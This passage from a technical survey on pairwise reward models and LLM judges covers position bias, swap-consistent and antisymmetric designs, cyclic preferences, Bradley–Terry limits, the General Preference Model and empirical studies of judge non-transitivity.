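### Calling a tie when the orders disagree

Another rule accepts a verdict only if both orders agree, and otherwise declares a tie. If the judge returns only a winner and a tie counts as half a win, this gives the same result as averaging the two verdicts. The rules differ when the judge reports how strongly it prefers the winner. If the judge prefers the candidate by 2 in one order and the other response by 1 after the swap, averaging keeps a preference of 0.5 for the candidate, while the tie rule discards it.

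*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the tie rule to a general-purpose language model that judges responses for reinforcement learning. The judge lists the important differences between two responses, turns them into weighted criteria and scores the pair on each. It does this in both orders, and a program combines the scores from each order into one preference. If the two preferences are opposite, the program labels the pair "Same".

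Across six judge models and four public benchmarks, between 4.7% and 28.3% of pairs got this label. The rate was higher during reinforcement learning, starting at about 30% and rising to 45% by step 70, where it leveled off. By then, nearly half of the comparisons used two judge calls without producing a preference. Jia and colleagues explain that the rate is higher in training because responses from the same policy resemble one another more than the responses in a benchmark do.

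Jia and colleagues consider these ties useful because they remove ambiguous comparisons that would add noise or encourage reward hacking. Their training also drops a prompt when too many of its comparisons are ties. This makes sense when two responses are almost equally good, but a strong position bias can also produce contradictory verdicts on a pair with a real difference, and labeling both cases as ties hides the difference between them. Awuni and colleagues note the same problem with their own method, which loses any real preference on pairs whose verdict reverses.

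Some of the second calls may be avoidable. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained linear classifiers on four judges' internal activations during a single call. The classifiers were better at predicting which verdicts would flip than a baseline that didn't use activations. A developer could query the judge again only when a flip looked likely, but would not notice any flips the classifier missed.

### Building antisymmetry into the network

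A network can also satisfy swap consistency by design. Let f(x, y, y′) be the raw output of any network that reads both responses, and define the preference as

s(x, y, y′) = ½ · [ f(x, y, y′) − f(x, y′, y) ]

Swapping y and y′ swaps the two terms, so s changes sign exactly, which makes it antisymmetric. In the example, the log-odds of a win from first place are 0.847 for A and −0.201 for B. Half the difference is 0.524, which gives A a win probability of 0.628. This differs slightly from 0.625 because the method averages log-odds instead of probabilities.

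If the developer also uses this formula during training, the loss depends only on the part of the output that remains after the subtraction. The network still has to run twice for each comparison, once in each order. The method also needs a number from each run, so it is hard to use with judges that write their verdicts as text.

A network can avoid the second joint run by encoding each response separately and then combining the two encodings with an antisymmetric formula. But it then can't use attention to compare the responses directly, which was the main reason for reading them together.

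None of these remedies guarantees transitivity, which depends on verdicts across three different pairs, because swap consistency only requires the two verdicts on the same pair to agree. In the earlier cyclic example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. A swap-consistent model can still have this cycle, since all three preferences can stay the same when the responses swap places.

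Position bias can also make a judge's preferences look cyclic. If a judge always picks the response shown first and sees A before B, B before C and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Averaging over both orders turns all three results into ties, so it removes this cycle but would leave the previous one intact.

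## Cyclic preferences and what a single score cannot represent

If a cycle remains after averaging over both orders of the responses, it is in the preferences themselves, and no set of scores can reproduce it. We assume from here on that the probabilities are swap consistent.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

If preferences were certain, transitivity would mean that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. There are several ways to extend this to probabilities. Take any three responses with P(A ≻ B) ≥ ½ and P(B ≻ C) ≥ ½. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

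P(A ≻ C) ≥ ½

and strong stochastic transitivity requires that

P(A ≻ C) ≥ max( P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) )

The weak condition rules out cyclic majority preferences. The strong condition also requires people to prefer A to C at least as reliably as they prefer A to B or B to C.

Bradley–Terry implies both. If P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are each at least 1/2, then r(A) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(C). The gap between r(A) and r(C) is the sum of the gaps between r(A) and r(B) and between r(B) and r(C), so it is at least as large as either. Because the logistic function is increasing, P(A ≻ C) is at least as large as both P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C).

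The same proof works for any model that passes a score difference through a rising curve. No such model can turn two preferences of 0.70 into an implied preference of 0.60. The Thurstone model, for example, uses the cumulative normal curve in place of the logistic function and gives 0.853, close to Bradley–Terry's 0.845.

| P(A ≻ C), when P(A ≻ B) = P(B ≻ C) = 0.70 | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
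|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.30 | No | No | No |

### A cycle from three consistent people

Preferences can be cyclic even if every person who contributed to them is consistent. The standard example is the Condorcet paradox, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three people read three responses to the same question, and each cares most about a different quality:

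| Reader | Cares most about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Accuracy | A, B, C |
| Second | Clarity | B, C, A |
| Third | Brevity | C, A, B |

Suppose three readers compare responses A, B and C. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, and together these majority preferences form a cycle. A developer who pools these comparisons to train a reward model has cyclic data, although none of the readers made a mistake.

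One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Someone who always picks the response that is better on two of the three qualities would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

### When some reward exists

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no pair is exactly tied, a reward can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The reward only has to satisfy r(y) > r(y′) whenever P(y ≻ y′) > ½. The size of the gap between the rewards doesn't matter, so the result covers far more than Bradley–Terry.

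One direction is immediate. A cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) larger than itself.

For the other direction, if there is no cycle, one response must beat all the others. Otherwise, every response would lose to another, and moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it would eventually lead back to a response already visited, completing a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

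Liu and colleagues also prove that in any cycle, some three of the responses form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. If C beats A, then A, B and C form one. The same argument shortens longer cycles, so a developer can check 16 responses for cycles by examining their 560 triples.

Without ties, having no cycle is the same as weak stochastic transitivity. Preferences of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60 therefore satisfy this condition, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 put the responses in the right order. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any scores will reproduce the probabilities.

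### How likely cycles are

People can rank three responses in six ways. Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among these six rankings, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version, at least three labelers independently rank n responses, and every ranking is equally likely. Then, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂,

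P(the majority preferences contain a cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

Three labelers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 combinations, and the majority preference is cyclic in 12 of them. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Sixteen responses contain five triples that share no responses, and the rankings within those triples are independent. The chance that at least one of the five is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)⁵, or about 25%, so the chance of a cycle somewhere among the sixteen responses is at least that high. With 300 responses and 100 separate triples, this lower bound rises to about 99.7%.

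In the second version, some responses are better than others, and each response y has a positive weight λ(y). Each labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The bound keeps the same form if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

These two theorems don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences accurately. In the second version, the probability that a randomly chosen labeler ranks y above y′ is λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(y′)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ(y) as the score, so the population's preferences contain no cycle, and a reward model trained on enough comparisons could learn every probability correctly.

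The cycles arise because the majority vote of a few labelers can differ by chance from the population's. If a fixed set of responses all have different weights, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the number of labelers grows. In the first version, the population is evenly split on every pair, so it has no majority preferences to represent.

The Condorcet example and the 6% simulation concern whole populations. But there is no reason to think real populations are spread evenly over all possible divisions, so only measurement can show how often cycles occur.

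### What Bradley–Terry makes of a cycle

In the earlier cycle, each preference has probability 0.7. If the training data contains each pair equally often, each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each response's predicted overall win rate equals its actual one. The three scores must therefore be equal, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair.

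Its average loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. A model that gave the true probabilities would reach

−0.7 · log 0.7 − 0.3 · log 0.3 = 0.611

Moving the scores apart raises the average loss. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C lower the loss to 0.674 on two of the pairs but raise it to 0.738 on the pair of C and A, for an average of 0.696. A larger network or more data wouldn't help either, because the restriction is in the formula.

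Equal scores are also correct when people are indifferent between all three responses, so the reward model can't distinguish a cycle from indifference. If these three responses made up a GRPO group, each would get an advantage of zero, even though 70% of people prefer the same response in each pair.

When some pairs are compared much more often than others, the fitted scores can give a confident ranking that hides the cycle. Suppose 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% are between B and C, and only 10% are between C and A. The best fit then ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.71, although people actually prefer C with probability 0.70. If the rare pair were A and B instead, the best fit to the same preferences would rank B first.

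Pukdee and colleagues, who proved that the loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry probabilities, also tested what happens as the data grows. They built one synthetic set of preferences that follows Bradley–Terry and another that doesn't, designed so that the best-fitting scores were the same for both. They then trained small networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons:

| Preferences | Comparisons | Error in the scores | Average error in the probabilities |
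|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 128 | 0.242 | 6.9 points |
| Bradley–Terry | 131,072 | 0.098 | 2.8 points |
| Not Bradley–Terry | 128 | 0.253 | 10.2 points |
| Not Bradley–Terry | 131,072 | 0.073 | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the best fit in both cases. But when the preferences didn't follow Bradley–Terry, the predicted probabilities stayed far from the true ones, because even the best fit didn't match them.

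Pukdee and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model when someone produced the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then not independent. Developers can check their own data for such pairs.

A Bradley–Terry fit can get the order wrong even when there is no cycle. Suppose C is a copy of B with an obvious typo, so B beats C with probability 0.95. Response A is quite different from both and beats each of them with probability 0.55, so a reward that captures the majority preferences must rank A first. But if each pair is compared equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because B almost always beats C. The best fit therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A with probability 0.61.

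These preferences satisfy weak but not strong stochastic transitivity, because A beats C less reliably than B does. Under the strong condition, a response that beats another also does at least as well against every third response. Its overall win rate is therefore at least as high as the other's, so scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison never reverse the majority's order.

### Whether preserving the order is enough

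Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not produce accurate probabilities, because its purpose is to identify good responses. They call this requirement order consistency. If r is the true reward, h(r) is just as good for any strictly increasing function h.

Bradley–Terry is one way to pursue order consistency, and Sun and colleagues propose a simpler one. They train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers and use its logit as the score, much as Zhao and colleagues did for their pointwise model. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs across six language models, two datasets and several levels of labeling noise, and report that the classifiers are an effective alternative to Bradley–Terry.

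Their argument is right for best-of-n sampling, where only the top response matters, but weaker for reinforcement learning. In GRPO, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 have the same order but give advantages of 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82, so training now discourages the middle response instead of treating it as neutral.

The argument also assumes that every response has a true, fixed utility. Sun and colleagues assume that labelers are more likely to choose correctly when the utilities are further apart, which implies strong stochastic transitivity. That condition excludes both the cycle and the typo example.

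When preferences are cyclic, any ranking of A, B and C contradicts at least one of the three majorities. When each majority is 70%, the best ranking correctly predicts 57% of individual choices, whereas a model that can represent the cycle predicts 70%.

### Giving each response several numbers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model (GPM), which still reads each response separately but describes it with several numbers. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and a small output layer turns the model's final internal state into a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers come in pairs, (a₁, b₁) to (a_k, b_k), and the model scales the list to length 1.

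A second small layer uses only the prompt to give each pair of numbers a nonnegative weight, λ₁ to λ_k. Zhang and colleagues intend the pairs to represent different aspects of quality, such as helpfulness and style, and the weights to reflect how much each aspect matters for the prompt.

The model then combines the embeddings of two responses, y and y′, into the log-odds that y is better:

s(x, y, y′) = λ₁ · (a₁b′₁ − b₁a′₁) + … + λ_k · (a_kb′_k − b_ka′_k)

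Zhang and colleagues train the model on ordinary comparisons with the usual pairwise loss.

The formula is antisymmetric (Zhang and colleagues call it skew-symmetric), so the model is swap consistent without a second run. Before the scaling to length 1, Bradley–Terry is a special case. If there is only one pair, λ is 1, and b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a − a′, the difference between two scores.

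With a single pair of numbers and the scaling, each response is a point on a circle at some angle θ, and the formula becomes

s(x, y, y′) = λ · sin(θ′ − θ)

If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the turns from A to B, B to C and C to A are each 120°, and sin 120° is 0.866. With λ = 0.978, all three log-odds are 0.847, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. This model reaches the loss of 0.611, which no set of single scores can reach. If all the responses lie within less than half the circle, there is no cycle and the angles give an order.

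### How much the embeddings can express

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any n responses, embeddings of 2n numbers can reproduce any swap-consistent set of log-odds. In their construction, n of the numbers in each response's embedding act as a label, with a 1 in that response's own position and 0 everywhere else. The other n are its log-odds against each response, divided by two. When the formula combines two embeddings, each label picks out the matching half from the other embedding, and the two halves add up to the right log-odds.

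This construction is essentially a lookup table. It shows that suitable embeddings exist, but not that a network can learn to produce them for responses outside its training data.

A second theorem reduces the requirement to n numbers for n responses when n is even. Embeddings of eight numbers can therefore represent any preferences among eight responses, but not every possible set of preferences among 16. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings of two to eight numbers in their experiments.

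The main practical advantage of processing each response separately is that it takes less computation. Comparing 16 responses takes 16 runs of the language model, followed by simple arithmetic for each of the 120 pairs. A model that processes two responses together needs 120 runs to cover every pair once, and 240 to cover both orders.

### What the tests found

To test the GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They changed the criterion between comparisons, so A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

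A model that gives each response a single score must get at least one preference in a three-way cycle wrong, so the Bradley–Terry model could reach at most 66.7% accuracy on complete cycles. It came within about five points of that limit on three of the four datasets, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as behaving like a random guess. The test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons but used different pairs, and training ran for 50 passes. The result shows that the GPM can fit cycles, but it is weak evidence that the GPM would predict them on new prompts.

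The second test used RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons:

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | GPM, two numbers | GPM, best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% |

The gain was large for the smaller model and modest for the larger one. The gain probably has little to do with cycles, since a single comparison with a known winner can't contain one. The GPM also differs from the baseline in its output layers and in how it scales its scores, and either difference could have contributed.

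Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of reward model to train Llama 3 8B, and evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. They tried two sizes of reward model, two training methods and three rounds of training. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, training with the GPM gave a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons.

The GPM also led to longer responses in all 12 comparisons. The largest gap was between an average of 3,249 tokens with the GPM and 1,969 with Bradley–Terry. AlpacaEval also reports a win rate that corrects for the judge's preference for length, and Bradley–Terry did better on it in 10 of the 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM may better recognize the value of comprehensive answers, but the corrected win rates fit a simpler explanation, that much of its advantage came from length.

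### Cycles don't require joint input

The GPM can represent cycles although it never reads two responses together. Conversely, a model can read several responses together and be unable to express a cycle among them, if it gives each one a single score. How many responses a model reads at once is therefore a separate question from whether it can represent cycles:

| Model | Responses read at once | Can it represent a cycle among three responses? |
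|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | One | No |
| GPM | One | Yes |
| DeepSeek-GRM, scoring all three together | Three | No |
| PairRanker | Two | Yes |

PairRanker can represent a cycle because a response's score may depend on which response it is compared with. When DeepSeek-GRM scores three responses in one reading, the scores always rank them, apart from ties.

A developer who is worried about cycles could therefore use embeddings instead of running the model on every pair. But the GPM has to summarize each response in an embedding before comparing them, so it can't compare them directly through attention, as a model that reads both together can. If joint input has an advantage, it would be better judgments about individual pairs, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

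## How often pairwise models produce cycles, and what the cycles mean

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by comparing each one with the same reference model, so if the judge's preferences are cyclic, the ranking can depend on which reference is chosen. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two OpenAI judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, broke transitivity on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

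For each instruction, the judge compared every pair of responses from three systems. Xu and colleagues took the probability the judge gave to each response and averaged it over four calls, two with the responses in each order. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

### Two measures of intransitivity

The first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three results contradict one another. A cycle is a contradiction, but so are some results with ties, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beating C. Xu and colleagues also repeated the count without ties, so that any probability above 0.5 was a win and only true cycles remained:

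| Systems compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two similar systems | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two similar systems far ahead of one | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

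A judge that chose at random between the responses in each pair would produce a cycle on 25% of instructions, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cyclic. Both judges produced cycles far less often.

The tie rule accounts for most of the higher figures, and it can penalize a consistent judge. If a judge follows Bradley–Terry and gives A over B and B over C a probability of 0.52 each, it must give A over C a probability of 0.54. The rule counts the first two results as ties and the third as a win, and it treats that combination as a contradiction.

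GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended so heavily on the order of the responses that averaging over both orders left many probabilities near 0.5, which produced many ties. Without the tie rule, it had fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo on two of the four sets of systems. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for long responses, which can't produce a cycle by itself.

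The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, predicts each pair's probability from the other two pairs:

predicted P(A ≻ B) = σ( s(x, A, C) − s(x, B, C) )

It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities and averages it over the three pairs. This divergence is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.112 and 0.143, and GPT-3.5-Turbo between 0.259 and 0.265.

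This measure tests whether the log-odds add up, a much stricter requirement than having no cycles. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.99. Its preferences are transitive, but the formula gives a probability of only 0.50 for A over B. The judge would score about 0.13 with natural logarithms, or 0.19 with base-2 logarithms, which is no better than most of GPT-4-Turbo's scores.

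### Why similar systems produce more cycles

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three systems it compared were all similar. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all 6,840 ordered triples of 20 systems, where intransitivity was highest among systems with nearly equal win rates.

Random variation alone would produce this pattern. Suppose a judge's probabilities follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but the developer draws one verdict for each pair. If a, b and c are the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, then

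P(cycle) = a · b · (1 − c) + (1 − a) · (1 − b) · c

| P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) | P(A ≻ C) | Chance that the three verdicts form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 24% |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2% |

This judge's single verdicts on close responses often form cycles, even though its underlying preferences contain none. Xu and colleagues found much lower rates because they averaged probabilities over several calls instead of drawing one verdict.

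Position bias adds to the problem. For the three similar systems, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and only one of those had a cycle, while 22 of the other 588 did. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause because some cycles remain when the order makes no difference, but for these three systems only one instruction supports that argument.

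### What happens to a leaderboard

Cycles on single instructions mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all 805 instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates contained no cycle among any three of the 20 systems. A cycle appeared when they used only one call per comparison, with the two responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

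The rankings still depended on the reference model. Xu and colleagues ranked the systems 20 times, using each in turn as the reference, and only 20% of the systems kept the same position throughout.

The proposed remedy is a round-robin, in which every system plays every other and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into scores, so the scores no longer depend on a single opponent. The round-robin raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 85.4% without a correction for response length, and from 95.0% to 96.4% with one. Correcting for length therefore helped more than the round-robin did.

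Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons than a full round-robin. A new system first plays a random opponent, then repeatedly plays the remaining opponent with the closest score. A system joining a leaderboard of 20 plays five opponents, and the resulting rankings matched human preferences almost as well as the round-robin rankings did.

### Reasoning can improve accuracy and still add cycles

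Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before giving its verdict made it less sensitive to the order of the responses, but its preferences formed cycles more often. On the three similar systems, the number of instructions with no flipped verdicts rose from 217 to 301, and the number with a cycle rose from 23 to 47.

Written reasoning can make a judge's final probabilities more extreme, which may explain the extra cycles. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. If a judge with such extreme probabilities reverses its verdict when the responses swap places, it gives a response a probability near 1 in one order and near 0 in the other. The average is close to 0.5, so a trivial difference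 decides the winner and can complete a cycle.

Wang and colleagues tested four judges on two benchmarks, and reasoning made their pairwise rankings more accurate in seven of the eight cases, so the extra cycles don't necessarily mean that reasoning makes judges worse. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 68.6% to 74.2% on RewardBench. The exception was GPT-4o, which fell from 90.5% to 88.6% on the same benchmark.

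Even a pointwise judge can produce cycles if it gives each response a distribution of scores. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 9, and each response has three equally likely scores:

| Response | Possible scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If the developer draws a new score for each response in every comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Wang and colleagues include this comparison, called the probability of superiority, among their methods. Comparing the means instead gives each response a single score, so there is no cycle, and all three tie.

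### Filtering cycles out of a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge on a larger judge's verdicts, and the small judge may learn the cycles in them. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by filtering the verdicts first. The researchers had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 systems in both orders, then built a tournament graph for each question. Each response is a point, and an arrow runs from the loser of each comparison to the winner. If the two orders give different verdicts, arrows run both ways to mark a tie.

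Responses belong to the same strongly connected component if you can get from each of them to all the others by following the arrows. Yu and colleagues count a response as non-transitive if its component has at least three responses and isn't made up entirely of ties. On test questions with seven responses each, 67.96% of the responses judged by Qwen2.5-Max met this definition.

The share of triples that are cyclic can be much lower than that two-thirds figure. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses in a perfect order, except that the seventh beats the first. A cycle now runs through all seven, so the measure is 100%, although 20 of the 21 verdicts fit the order and only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. Ties between neighbors in the ranking can have the same effect.

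The filter ranks the responses in each component by their number of wins and treats equal numbers as ties. It then keeps only the original verdicts that agree with this ranking. In the example, the first and second responses have five wins each, and the sixth and seventh have one each. The filter therefore discards the surprising verdict and the reasonable verdicts within those two pairs. In a cycle of three, every response has one win, so the filter discards all three verdicts.

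About 80% of the data survived. Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge, and compared the result with training on all the data and on a random 80%. These are averages over five datasets:

| Training data | Responses in non-transitive components |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| All verdicts | 59.9% |
| Random 80% of verdicts | 60.1% |
| Filtered verdicts | 46.7% |

The random control shows that the improvement came from which verdicts the filter removed, not from using less data. The reduction also held on questions from other datasets. The small judge became much more consistent than its teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, but its agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, still below the teacher's 68.9%.

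### The case that cycles are errors

If cycles are errors, stronger judges should produce fewer of them and near-ties should produce more. The evidence is clear for near-ties but mixed for stronger judges. GPT-4-Turbo's large advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo depended on counting ties. On Yu and colleagues' measure, Qwen2.5-Max did better than the untrained 7B model, but Auto-J, a 13B judge built on the older Llama 2, scored 56.6%, better than both.

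We would also expect more cycles among near-ties if judges apply several criteria. A response that is better in every way wins whatever the criterion, but when one response is more rigorous and the other more vivid, the verdict depends on which quality the judge emphasizes. Yu and colleagues suggest that cycles arise both from differences too small for the judge to detect and from responses having different strengths.

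These judges are also old, so their cycle rates may not apply to current frontier models. The GPT-4-Turbo version was a preview from November 2023, the GPT-4o version is from August 2024, and Qwen2.5-Max is from early 2025.

### The case for several coherent orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's cycles can come from several transitive orderings. They tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, with four prompts and with the two items in both orders.

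Chawla and colleagues tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered each triple by average win rate and measured how far P(A ≻ C) fell below the larger of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C). If P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both 0.70 and P(A ≻ C) is 0.60, the shortfall is 0.10, even though there is no cycle. The average shortfall was larger than in data simulated from a single noisy ordering, even when they kept the prompt and presentation order fixed.

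Some of the violations were real cycles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

To explain such results, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

On each call, the model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. It then picks a response by coin toss with probability αₖ, and otherwise picks according to that ordering's scores, θ. Three orderings used equally often can therefore produce a cycle, as the three readers do in the Condorcet example.

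In most cases, the mixture matched or beat single-ordering models on pairs left out of the fit, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral choices. But it can't explain every violation. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering there too. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, where a model's errors on related items move together.

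A model can produce several coherent orderings that are all wrong. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes ranked Denver third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York, and sometimes 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so both orderings are wrong. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and apply the idea of plural values only to subjective tasks.

Comparing older and newer models also suggests that the cause depends on the task. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, the excess shortfall on city populations fell from 0.0303 to 0.0002, as expected if better knowledge removes errors. On the moral choices, it rose from 0.0393 to 0.0859. From Gemma 3 12B to Gemma 4 31B, however, the excess shortfall fell on all four tasks.

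### What could separate the explanations

A mixture of orderings can't produce arbitrarily strong cycles. Any one ordering can satisfy at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so for any mixture

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to Chawla and colleagues' model, because random rankings can reproduce both its Bradley–Terry probabilities and its coin tosses. If the three probabilities in a cycle are each 0.70, they add up to 2.1. This exceeds the limit of 2, so no mixture of transitive orderings can explain the cycle, and some of the judge's individual calls would have to follow cyclic preferences. It takes about 250 calls per pair, split evenly between the two response orders, for the excess to reach two standard errors. A sum below 2 would be consistent with a mixture but wouldn't prove one.

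Developers could also ask the model to judge by a single criterion, such as accuracy. If cycles come from switching between criteria, this should remove many of them. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test by giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist for each instruction, and the number of cycles stayed at 23. This is only weak evidence against the idea that mixed criteria cause the cycles, because they suspect the automatically generated checklists were too coarse to capture small differences.

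A third test is to ask the judge for all three verdicts in one call. If the judge uses one ordering per call, each set of verdicts should be transitive, even if the ordering changes between calls. But verdicts might also be transitive because the judge keeps later ones consistent with those it has already written, so transitive verdicts would be less informative than cyclic ones.

None of these four studies shows that human preferences contain cycles that sampling noise can't explain. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes on the moral choices. One ordering in the fitted mixture, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26%, protects doctors and executives. But the votes come from many people, who presumably disagree, and a mixture of orderings need not produce a cycle. The published transitivity tests cover the seven language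 models but not the human votes.

Small samples can easily make preferences look cyclic. The jokes dataset has five human judgments per pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 69% prefer A to C, which fits Bradley–Terry. With five independent votes on each pair, the majorities would still form a cycle about 16% of the time. A convincing human study would need many votes on every pair in a triple, as well as repeated judgments from the same people to distinguish individuals with cyclic preferences from a group of consistent people who disagree.

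## Whether seeing both responses gives better judgments

The usual argument for showing a judge both responses starts from the observation that people find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to mark either one out of ten. For reward models, the argument has three premises. Absolute scales drift, so a 7 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 7 on another. Similar responses get similar or identical scores, which hides real differences between them. And a judge who compares two responses directly can ignore what they share and assess only the differences. The argument doesn't depend on preferences containing cycles.

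### Drifting scales

People use the same rating scale differently. When annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs agreed more closely. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's was 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings.

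A single reward model avoids differences between annotators, but its scale can still shift from prompt to prompt. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shifted greatly with the prompt's language, though the order of the responses mostly stayed the same. Judges were usually about as likely in Russian and Italian as in English to score the better response at least as high as the worse one, but some reward models lost seven or eight points of accuracy.

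If the scores of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, GRPO cancels the shift and best-of-n still picks the same response. The first premise therefore matters little in the settings where reward models are used most. It still matters when developers compare scores across prompts, as Meta did to find difficult ones.

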